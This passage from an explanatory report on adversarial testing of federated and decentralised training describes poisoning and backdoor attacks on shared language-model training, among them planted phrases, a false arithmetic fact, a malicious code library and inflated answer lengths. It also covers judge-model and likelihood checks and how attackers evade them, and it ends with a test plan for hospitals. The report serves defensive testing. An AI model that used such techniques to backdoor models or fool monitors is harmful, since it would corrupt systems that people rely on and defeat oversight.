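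The main experiments had four participants, one of them malicious, and used models with 1.5 billion parameters. Within 40 rounds, the honest participants' models put the phrase in almost all of their answers. Another attack taught these models that 2 + 2 = 5, with about 90% success. A third got them to import the attacker's code library in more than half of their programs. The attacker could add malicious code to that library after people started using the model. The last attack more than doubled the length of the answers, which would make the model more expensive to run.

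In some systems, each participant chooses its own questions and writes all the answers to them, which gives an attacker complete control of a group. Suppose a share p of the group contains correct, poisoned answers and the rest is nonsense. The total push towards the poisoned answers is p times their advantage, or

p × (1 − p)/√(p(1 − p)) = √(p(1 − p)).

This is largest when p is one half, so the attacker does best by submitting half poisoned answers and half nonsense. Blagoev and colleagues found that this kind of system remained vulnerable at lower attacker shares. When all participants answered the same questions, the phrase attack failed at very low attacker shares, because honest answers outnumbered the poisoned ones in every group.

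Keeping the correct answers secret didn't prevent the attacks. The attacker generated several solutions to each question, treated the most common answer as probably correct and built its poisoned solution around that answer.

### Checks on shared answers

In 2025, Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, using answers that outside participants generated by running the model. It used a method called TOPLOC to check that participants had run the right model. With each answer, the participant sends a compact fingerprint of the model's largest activations. A validator runs the finished answer through its own copy of the model in one pass, which is much faster than generating the answer, and compares the fingerprints. The comparison allows for small rounding differences between chips but can still detect a participant who used a smaller model or a different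 prompt.

Blagoev and colleagues tested two other checks. The first works when all participants have the same model. A participant runs each incoming answer through the model and rejects it if any token falls outside the 50 most likely at its position. In the second, a separate 14-billion-parameter model evaluates each answer and cancels the reward if it classifies the answer as malicious.

| Attack | Likelihood check | Judge model |
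|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrase | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| Attacker's code library | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| 2 + 2 = 5 | Failed | Models learned the error, then unlearned it |
| Longer answers | Failed | Failed |

The likelihood check probably missed the false sum because "5" is among the 50 likeliest tokens after "2 + 2 =". The judge caught more poisoned answers, accepting only about 2% of those with the false sum and 4% of those with the phrase, but it rejected a quarter of good, honest solutions. A larger judge, with 32 billion parameters, rejected only 4% of honest solutions but accepted 37% of those with the phrase. Blagoev and colleagues didn't test attackers who knew about the checks, and they note that an attacker might add text to an answer to manipulate the judge.

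### Correct computation can still do harm

To make answers longer, the attacker had the shared model write 80 answers to each question and submitted the longest of those with the highest reward. The model had produced all of these answers itself, so TOPLOC should accept them too. A length limit would help, but it could also cut off legitimate answers to difficult questions.

Blagoev and colleagues suggest making generation exactly reproducible. If everyone's software gave identical results and each participant published its random seed, others could regenerate an answer and compare it word for word. This would catch any edited answer, including one with 2 + 2 = 5. But an attacker who could choose the seed could try 80 of them and publish the one that gave the longest answer. The organiser would have to assign the seeds so that others could detect when a participant had used a different one.

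Checking a pipeline has a similar gap. In Ersoy and colleagues' attack, the attacker tampers with its layers and then runs them honestly, so an auditor who repeated the calculation with the attacker's current parameters would get the same activations. To find the tampering, the auditor would have to start from an earlier trusted copy and recompute every change since then. This would be hard in Agora, because copies of a stage drift apart between averaging steps even when everyone is honest.

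Recomputing all the training still wouldn't reveal poisoned data that the organisers had distributed by mistake.

Departing from the specified computation isn't always harmful. A strict check that participants ran the official training code would have rejected those in Covenant-72B who improved it, but accepted an attacker who ran it on poisoned data.

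## What the cases require of an adversarial test

The table compares the eight cases in the order in which they came up.

| Case | Who can join | What an attacker can see | Plausible attacker share | Strongest attack shown | Test that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboard backdoor | Any phone with the app | Every global model sent to its phones | Up to 0.01% of phones for crafted updates | One client in one round made the model complete a chosen sentence almost every time | Plant backdoors on common and rare phrases, and keep measuring after the attacker leaves |
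| Robust averaging rules | Simulated clients | Often the rule, sometimes other clients' updates | Depends on the federation; many tests used about 20% | With 20% attackers, a pill attack raised the error rate under FLTrust from about 11% to 58% | Let the attacker design an attack against the exact rule and settings |
| Phones and fake clients | Any device that passes the admission checks | Every global model sent to its devices | 0.1% for bad data, 0.01% for crafted updates, unknown for fake clients | With 17% fake clients, PoisonedFL ruined an image classifier under eight defences | Try to enrol emulated phones |
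| Dishonest server | The operator is already inside | All updates, or only their sum | One operator with full control | Sending clients different models exposed one client's update despite secure aggregation | Take the operator's place and try to recover planted data |
| Prize challenges | Swift and up to ten banks | Code, models and messages (red teams) | One bank in ten | Near-perfect recovery of the banks' warning flags | Repeat the privacy attacks, and have one bank falsify its flags |
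| Known organisations | Members approved by name | The global model | One member, with about 8% of the weight in FeTS | Three of ten members cut a language model's safety score from 66% to 11% | Send the model harmful requests during training, and attack the software |
| Covenant-72B | Anyone with eight B200 chips | Updates, training data and scoring code | About 6% of the average per identity | Very large updates disrupted an earlier run | Join a private copy as an ordinary participant and poison it |
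| No central server | Varies from assigned neighbours to open admission | Neighbours' models, one stage's traffic or everyone's answers | Up to a local majority | One pipeline stage planted a backdoor that worked on 94% of triggering requests | Put the attackers around one target or in one stage |

Benchmarks commonly assume that attackers make up 20% of participants. That is 2,000 times the production study's ceiling for crafted updates from phones, but far too low for a pipeline in which one participant runs a whole stage. Counting participants is a reasonable way to measure the attacker's share among phones, which all have similar weight. The amount of data each participant holds matters more among hospitals or banks, and the attacker's position matters more in a peer-to-peer network.

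A tiny share of malicious clients can still be dangerous if the attacker wants a backdoor. Just 8 clients out of 80,000 kept a keyboard backdoor working about half the time. That is 0.01% of clients, exactly the production study's upper limit. Clipping might have stopped them, but the production study tested only untargeted attacks at that share, so a keyboard operator would have to test clipping against backdoors itself.

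The cases also differ in whether an operator would notice the damage. The pill attack, PoisonedFL and the very large updates obviously harm the model. The other five attacks in the table leave ordinary accuracy almost unchanged, or steal data without changing the model.

### What official guidance leaves open

NIST covers hostile participants in most detail. Its taxonomy of attacks, NIST AI 100-2 (2025), states that attacks on a federated model's overall accuracy "usually require a large percentage of clients", but gives no figure. NIST also warns that motivated attackers can get past robust aggregation rules, and that clipping and differential privacy help only partly.

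NIST also considers poisoning difficult in practice, because the attacker needs control over training. The real cases it cites are Microsoft's Tay chatbot, Gmail's spam filter and the VirusTotal malware service, all of which kept learning from material that outsiders sent them. A federation gives every participant some control over training by design, so NIST's argument doesn't apply well there.

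The EU's AI Act has legal force. In the text the European Commission published in April 2026, Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their outputs or performance. Where appropriate, this includes measures against manipulation of the training data (data poisoning) and of "pre-trained components used in training" (model poisoning).

A crafted update from an enrolled hospital doesn't fit these definitions neatly, because the hospital has permission to take part and its update is neither a dataset nor a pre-trained component. If a hacker sent the update from the hospital's computer, the general duty to resist outsiders would probably apply. It is less clear whether the article covers a dishonest member, because it doesn't mention participants in shared training.

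The article doesn't apply yet. In July 2026, the EU postponed the high-risk rules through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, partly because the technical standards were late. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The National Law Review gives medical devices as an example of such products, so the later date probably applies to a hospital's diagnostic model. Systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. How to measure compliance is also a problem, and *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) examines it to help the people drafting standards and benchmarks.

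*TechDispatch on Federated Learning*, published by the European Data Protection Supervisor and its Spanish counterpart, is explicitly not a policy position. Goldstein, Peñalba and de Salvador Carrasco (2025) explain that nobody can compare one client's data with another's, and that phone owners lack the expertise to secure their devices. They suggest asking clients for statistics about their data, but a dishonest client can make these up. They are too optimistic in writing that operators can usually mitigate data poisoning by looking for outliers among the updates, since many attacks stay within the normal range. The paper doesn't discuss how many clients might be hostile.

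The fourth document is *AI Data Security* (2025), by the NSA, CISA and FBI in the United States and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. It recommends adversarial testing, but presents federated learning only as a way to protect privacy and doesn't cover participants who poison the model. Some of its advice is hard to follow in a federation. For example, a server can't remove suspicious data before training, as the document recommends, because it never sees the data.

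The agencies also advise that abrupt changes in a model suggest an attack, while slow ones suggest natural changes in the incoming data. An operator who relied on this could miss PoisonedFL, which pushes the model steadily in one direction. The document usefully warns that some large public image collections consist of links, and that an attacker can buy expired web domains they point to. For one collection, the agencies put the cost of effective poisoning at $60. If the members of a federation downloaded such a collection, an attacker could poison their training without controlling any of the members.

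None of the four documents gives an attacker share to test, so the tester has to work one out for each federation.

### An example with 40 hospitals

Suppose 40 hospitals train a model to find bleeding on head CT scans. They have 200,000 scans in total, an average of 5,000 each, and the largest hospital has 16,000. A university runs the server, which draws 20 hospitals at random in each of 300 rounds. One in ten of those drops out before sending its update. The organisers are choosing between two aggregation rules. One is an average weighted by number of scans, with norm clipping. The other is an unweighted trimmed mean that drops the three highest and three lowest values for each parameter.

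The testers start by listing everyone who can affect the training, including those who aren't members:

- A hospital sees the global model in the rounds it joins. It can change its scans, its labels, its update and the number of scans it claims to have.
- The university sees every update. It can change the averaging, the selection of hospitals and the model it sends to each one.
- The software supplier can change the program at all 40 hospitals and on the server.
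- A former member has old copies of the model and may still have a working password.

They also ask who runs each hospital's computers. In this example, the membership list doesn't show that six hospitals, including the largest, share one IT department.

### Choosing the attacker shares

The testers choose four groups of hostile hospitals and write down a reason for each.

| Hostile hospitals | Share of members | Share of scans | Reason |
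|---|---|---|---|
| One average hospital | 2.5% | 2.5% | A hacker steals one employee's password |
| The largest hospital | 2.5% | 8% | An insider works where the weight is greatest |
| The six with shared IT | 15% | 21% | One break-in reaches all of them |
| Twelve hospitals | 30% | 35% | Worst case: a second group of six falls to the same attack |

The largest hospital's influence is greater than 8% because only about 18 hospitals send updates in a typical round, which gives it about 17% of the weight whenever it takes part. It takes part in about 150 of the 300 rounds, so it could move the model by up to 25 times the clipping cap. Attackers with 0.01% of phones could move the model by up to 0.3 times the cap over 3,000 rounds. The good results for clipping on phones are therefore weak evidence that clipping would protect these hospitals.

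A dishonest hospital can also lie about how many scans it has. If an average hospital claims 50,000 scans instead of 5,000, its weight in a round rises from about 6% to 37%. The organisers can prevent this by fixing each hospital's maximum weight before training, and the testers should check that the server enforces it.

### Simulating the rounds

The simulation should draw hospitals at random, as the real server does, because fixing the number of attackers in each round can hide the worst rounds. If six hospitals are hostile, the 20 drawn include three of them on average, which is as many as the trimmed mean can drop at each end. But the server draws four or more hostile hospitals in about 33% of rounds, and in 96% of rounds if 12 are hostile.

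These figures assume that the attackers never drop out. A test should also keep them online throughout, because an attacker has every reason to keep its machines running. It should have honest hospitals drop out as often as they do in practice. If small hospitals with poor connections fail most often, attackers will have more weight than their share suggests.

Testers should also copy the real differences between hospitals instead of dividing the scans with a generic formula. Chen and colleagues point out that large hospitals tend to have fewer misdiagnoses than small ones and patients with different diseases choose different hospitals. The simulation might include two children's hospitals and several small hospitals with more labelling errors. An honest children's hospital could then look more suspicious than the attacker, and the test would show whether the defence excludes the honest hospital.

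### Choosing and checking the attacks

An insider might only change labels, for example by marking bleeds as normal. A backdoor could make the model miss bleeds on images from a portable scanner that only two hospitals use. In the test, attackers who can send crafted updates should try small shifts in every round, a push in one fixed direction over many rounds, and an attack designed against the chosen rule. They should know the clipping cap or the number of values the server drops. NIST cites a study in which researchers broke 13 published defences against misleading inputs by designing attacks for each one, and defences against poisoning are probably not much sturdier.

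Testers also have to decide what the attackers know about other hospitals. Several standard attacks, including Min-Max and inner-product manipulation, use honest clients' updates, as Zhang, Liu and colleagues explain in their survey. Six hostile hospitals can estimate these updates by training honestly on their own data. The testers should run the attack with these estimates, then again with the honest clients' real updates, in case an accomplice at the university leaks them.

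Every attack should first run against plain averaging without a defence. If it fails there, its failure against a defence is not evidence that the defence works, and the testers should check their code for mistakes. Such mistakes are common. Dao and colleagues found an error in the code for one attack, 3DFed, that made a defence much worse at detecting malicious updates. They also found that the published evaluation of another attack, Neurotoxin, used the same data to train the backdoor and to test it. To avoid this, the hospitals' testers should test the backdoor on triggering scans that the attacker never used in training.

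### Testing the server, the admission checks and the software

To test the server, a tester takes the university's place in an isolated copy of the federation and tries to reconstruct planted scans from the updates. The tester also sends the hospitals different models to see whether any of them notices, and uses canary clients to check any promise of differential privacy. If the federation has a validator, the validator needs a similar test.

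To check admission controls, a tester could apply on behalf of an invented 41st hospital, with plausible documents and a new email address. The organisers should record how far the application gets and who checks it. The tester should also try an old password from a hospital that has left.

The software needs the penetration testing described for NVIDIA FLARE, plus a check of the version installed at every hospital. If each hospital independently has a 95% chance of installing a security update on time, the chance that all 40 do so is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%. An organiser who checks only a few sites would probably miss any vulnerable ones.

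### Measurements and pass marks

The testers train several models without an attack to get a baseline. Suppose these models miss 12% of bleeds on scans from the portable scanner, and a poisoned model misses 15%. The attack has then added only three percentage points to the miss rate. With 400 held-out scans that show bleeds, the standard error of the baseline is about 1.6 points, so the test could barely detect a difference that small. It could easily detect a backdoor that made the model miss half of the bleeds.

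The testers record results after every round, along with how much they vary, as Chen and colleagues recommend. They also record the model's performance at each hospital. In one set of runs, the attack stops after round 250, which leaves 50 honest rounds to show whether the damage lasts. In another, the attack continues to the end, since an attacker may not leave early.

The organisers have to agree the pass marks before they see any results, or they may be tempted to excuse a bad one. These would be reasonable:

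| Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| One hostile hospital, average or largest | In each of the last 50 rounds, the model misses at most 5 percentage points more bleeds on triggering scans than the baseline, and at most 1 point more on all scans |
| Six hostile hospitals | The same limits, or an alarm within 10 rounds and a return to a clean copy of the model |
| Twelve hostile hospitals | The organisers can find and restore a clean copy within a day |
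| Hostile server | The tester recovers no recognisable scan out of 100 planted ones |
| Software | The tester's code can't reach patient records that training doesn't need |

The test sets no limit on the damage from 12 hostile hospitals because neither rule is likely to withstand them. It sets strict limits for a single hospital because one stolen password shouldn't be enough to hide bleeds from doctors.

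The testers should end the exercise at once if their code leaves the isolated copy, if a real patient's scan appears in a reconstruction, or if the model that doctors are using changes in any way.

### When to test again

According to *AI Data Security*, organisations should verify and validate a model each time new data enters it. In a federation, that could mean doing so every round. Running a full set of attacks every round would be impossible, but the server can automatically check accuracy, the size of updates and the results at each hospital.

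Full tests should follow any change that makes the old results doubtful, such as a new aggregation rule, clipping cap or major software version, or a change in membership. For example, if two more hospitals joined the shared IT department, one break-in would reach eight of the 40, but the earlier test covered only six. The organisers therefore need to hear about changes of ownership and IT supplier, which the hospitals might not think to report.

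### What 60 failed attacks prove

Suppose one attack fails in 60 runs out of 60. (A run counts as a success for the attacker if the model misses its pass mark, whatever the proportion of scans affected.) If the true chance of success is p, the chance of 60 independent failures is (1 − p)⁶⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest success rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

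p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%.

| Runs, all failures | Highest success rate still compatible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

If the testers divide 60 runs among six attacks, each attack gets only ten, and any one attack could still have a success rate of 26%. The runs must also be independent, with new starting parameters, new draws of hospitals and a new choice of which hospitals are hostile. Sixty attacks on one saved copy of the model would mostly show how robust that copy is.

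A 5% success rate is a serious risk if the attacker can keep trying. If the hospitals trained a new model every month and nobody noticed the failed attempts, the attacker would have a 46% chance of succeeding at least once in a year.

More runs are often practical in a simulation. One run of the ten-member language-model federation in *Safe-FedLLM* takes two and a half hours, so 60 runs take about six days and 299 take about a month. Better software can shorten this. Dao and colleagues report that simulating clients in parallel on four graphics chips made rounds with 100 clients more than seven times faster than in FLPoison.

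Extra runs can't rule out an attack that nobody has tried, like the pill attack that later got past FLTrust. Inspecting the finished model can't rule one out either. NIST cites research showing that backdoors are indistinguishable from natural features of the data unless the defender assumes something about the attack. A report on the hospitals' model should therefore list the attacks, the attacker shares and the number of runs for each, so that readers can see what the tests didn't cover.

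### Realistic or worst-case attackers

Chen and colleagues argue that tests should reflect what attackers can do in practice, and that operators should measure the risk with their own clients before adopting a complicated defence. This makes sense because a defence can reduce accuracy even when nobody attacks, as Krum did in the production study. An operator who prepared only for attacks that can't happen in practice might lose accuracy without gaining any protection.

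However, an assumption about how realistic attackers behave can depend on an unstated assumption about the defence. Chen and colleagues don't let attackers scale up their updates, partly because scaling harms ordinary accuracy and could give the attacker away. That risk matters to an attacker only if somebody is watching and can respond, and the server in their experiments had no defence. The hospitals' testers should allow scaling and check whether the organisers notice.

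Cao and Gong take the opposite view, that security depends on the worst case. This is right for harm that nobody can undo, such as the theft of patients' scans. For poisoning, a single worst-case test isn't very informative, because a large enough group of attackers will defeat almost any rule. Testers learn more by testing every number of hostile hospitals from one to 12 and recording each number at which the model fails. They need to test every number because more attackers don't always produce a stronger backdoor. If the model first fails with seven hostile hospitals, and one IT department controls six, an attacker who compromises that department needs only one more hospital.

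A realistic attacker share is also only an estimate. For example, a new flaw in a popular app could make compromised phones much cheaper than the production study assumed. The hospitals can be more confident about which of them share an IT department, but not about which have the same unpatched software. Given this uncertainty, the organisers should choose the defence that fails only at a higher attacker share, as long as it reduces accuracy only slightly.

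### Simulation or the live system

Most of these tests belong in a simulation, where testers can ruin hundreds of models without hurting anyone. But a simulation contains only what its designers put into it, and they may not know that one hospital still runs old software or that the person who receives the alarms is on holiday. A simulation of fake phones also can't show whether they would be able to join a real federation.

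A live exercise can answer such questions, but the organisers can't let testers poison a model that doctors rely on. Even a harmless-looking backdoor could change other predictions, and the organisers might not be able to remove it completely. Live exercises also allow very few runs, so they are poor evidence of how often an attack succeeds.

The best compromise is probably a shadow federation. The hospitals use their real computers, connections and staff to train a second model on public or synthetic scans, and nobody will use this model for patients. One hospital plays the attacker, and only a few organisers know which one. The exercise shows whether the alarms work, how long people take to respond and whether they can restore a clean copy of the model. The shadow federation would need its own passwords and could have no access to patient records, because a software flaw could otherwise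 let the test attack spread to the real system.

On the live system, testers can safely apply for membership under a false name, try expired passwords and check software versions. They can also ask the server's staff to calculate one round's average twice, with and without a hostile update, and discard the hostile version. This shows how the real rule and its settings treat the update, but not what would happen over 300 rounds. The whole programme would take much longer than the roughly three days per system that the prize challenges allowed, and the organisers would need extra time to fix flaws and repeat the failed tests.
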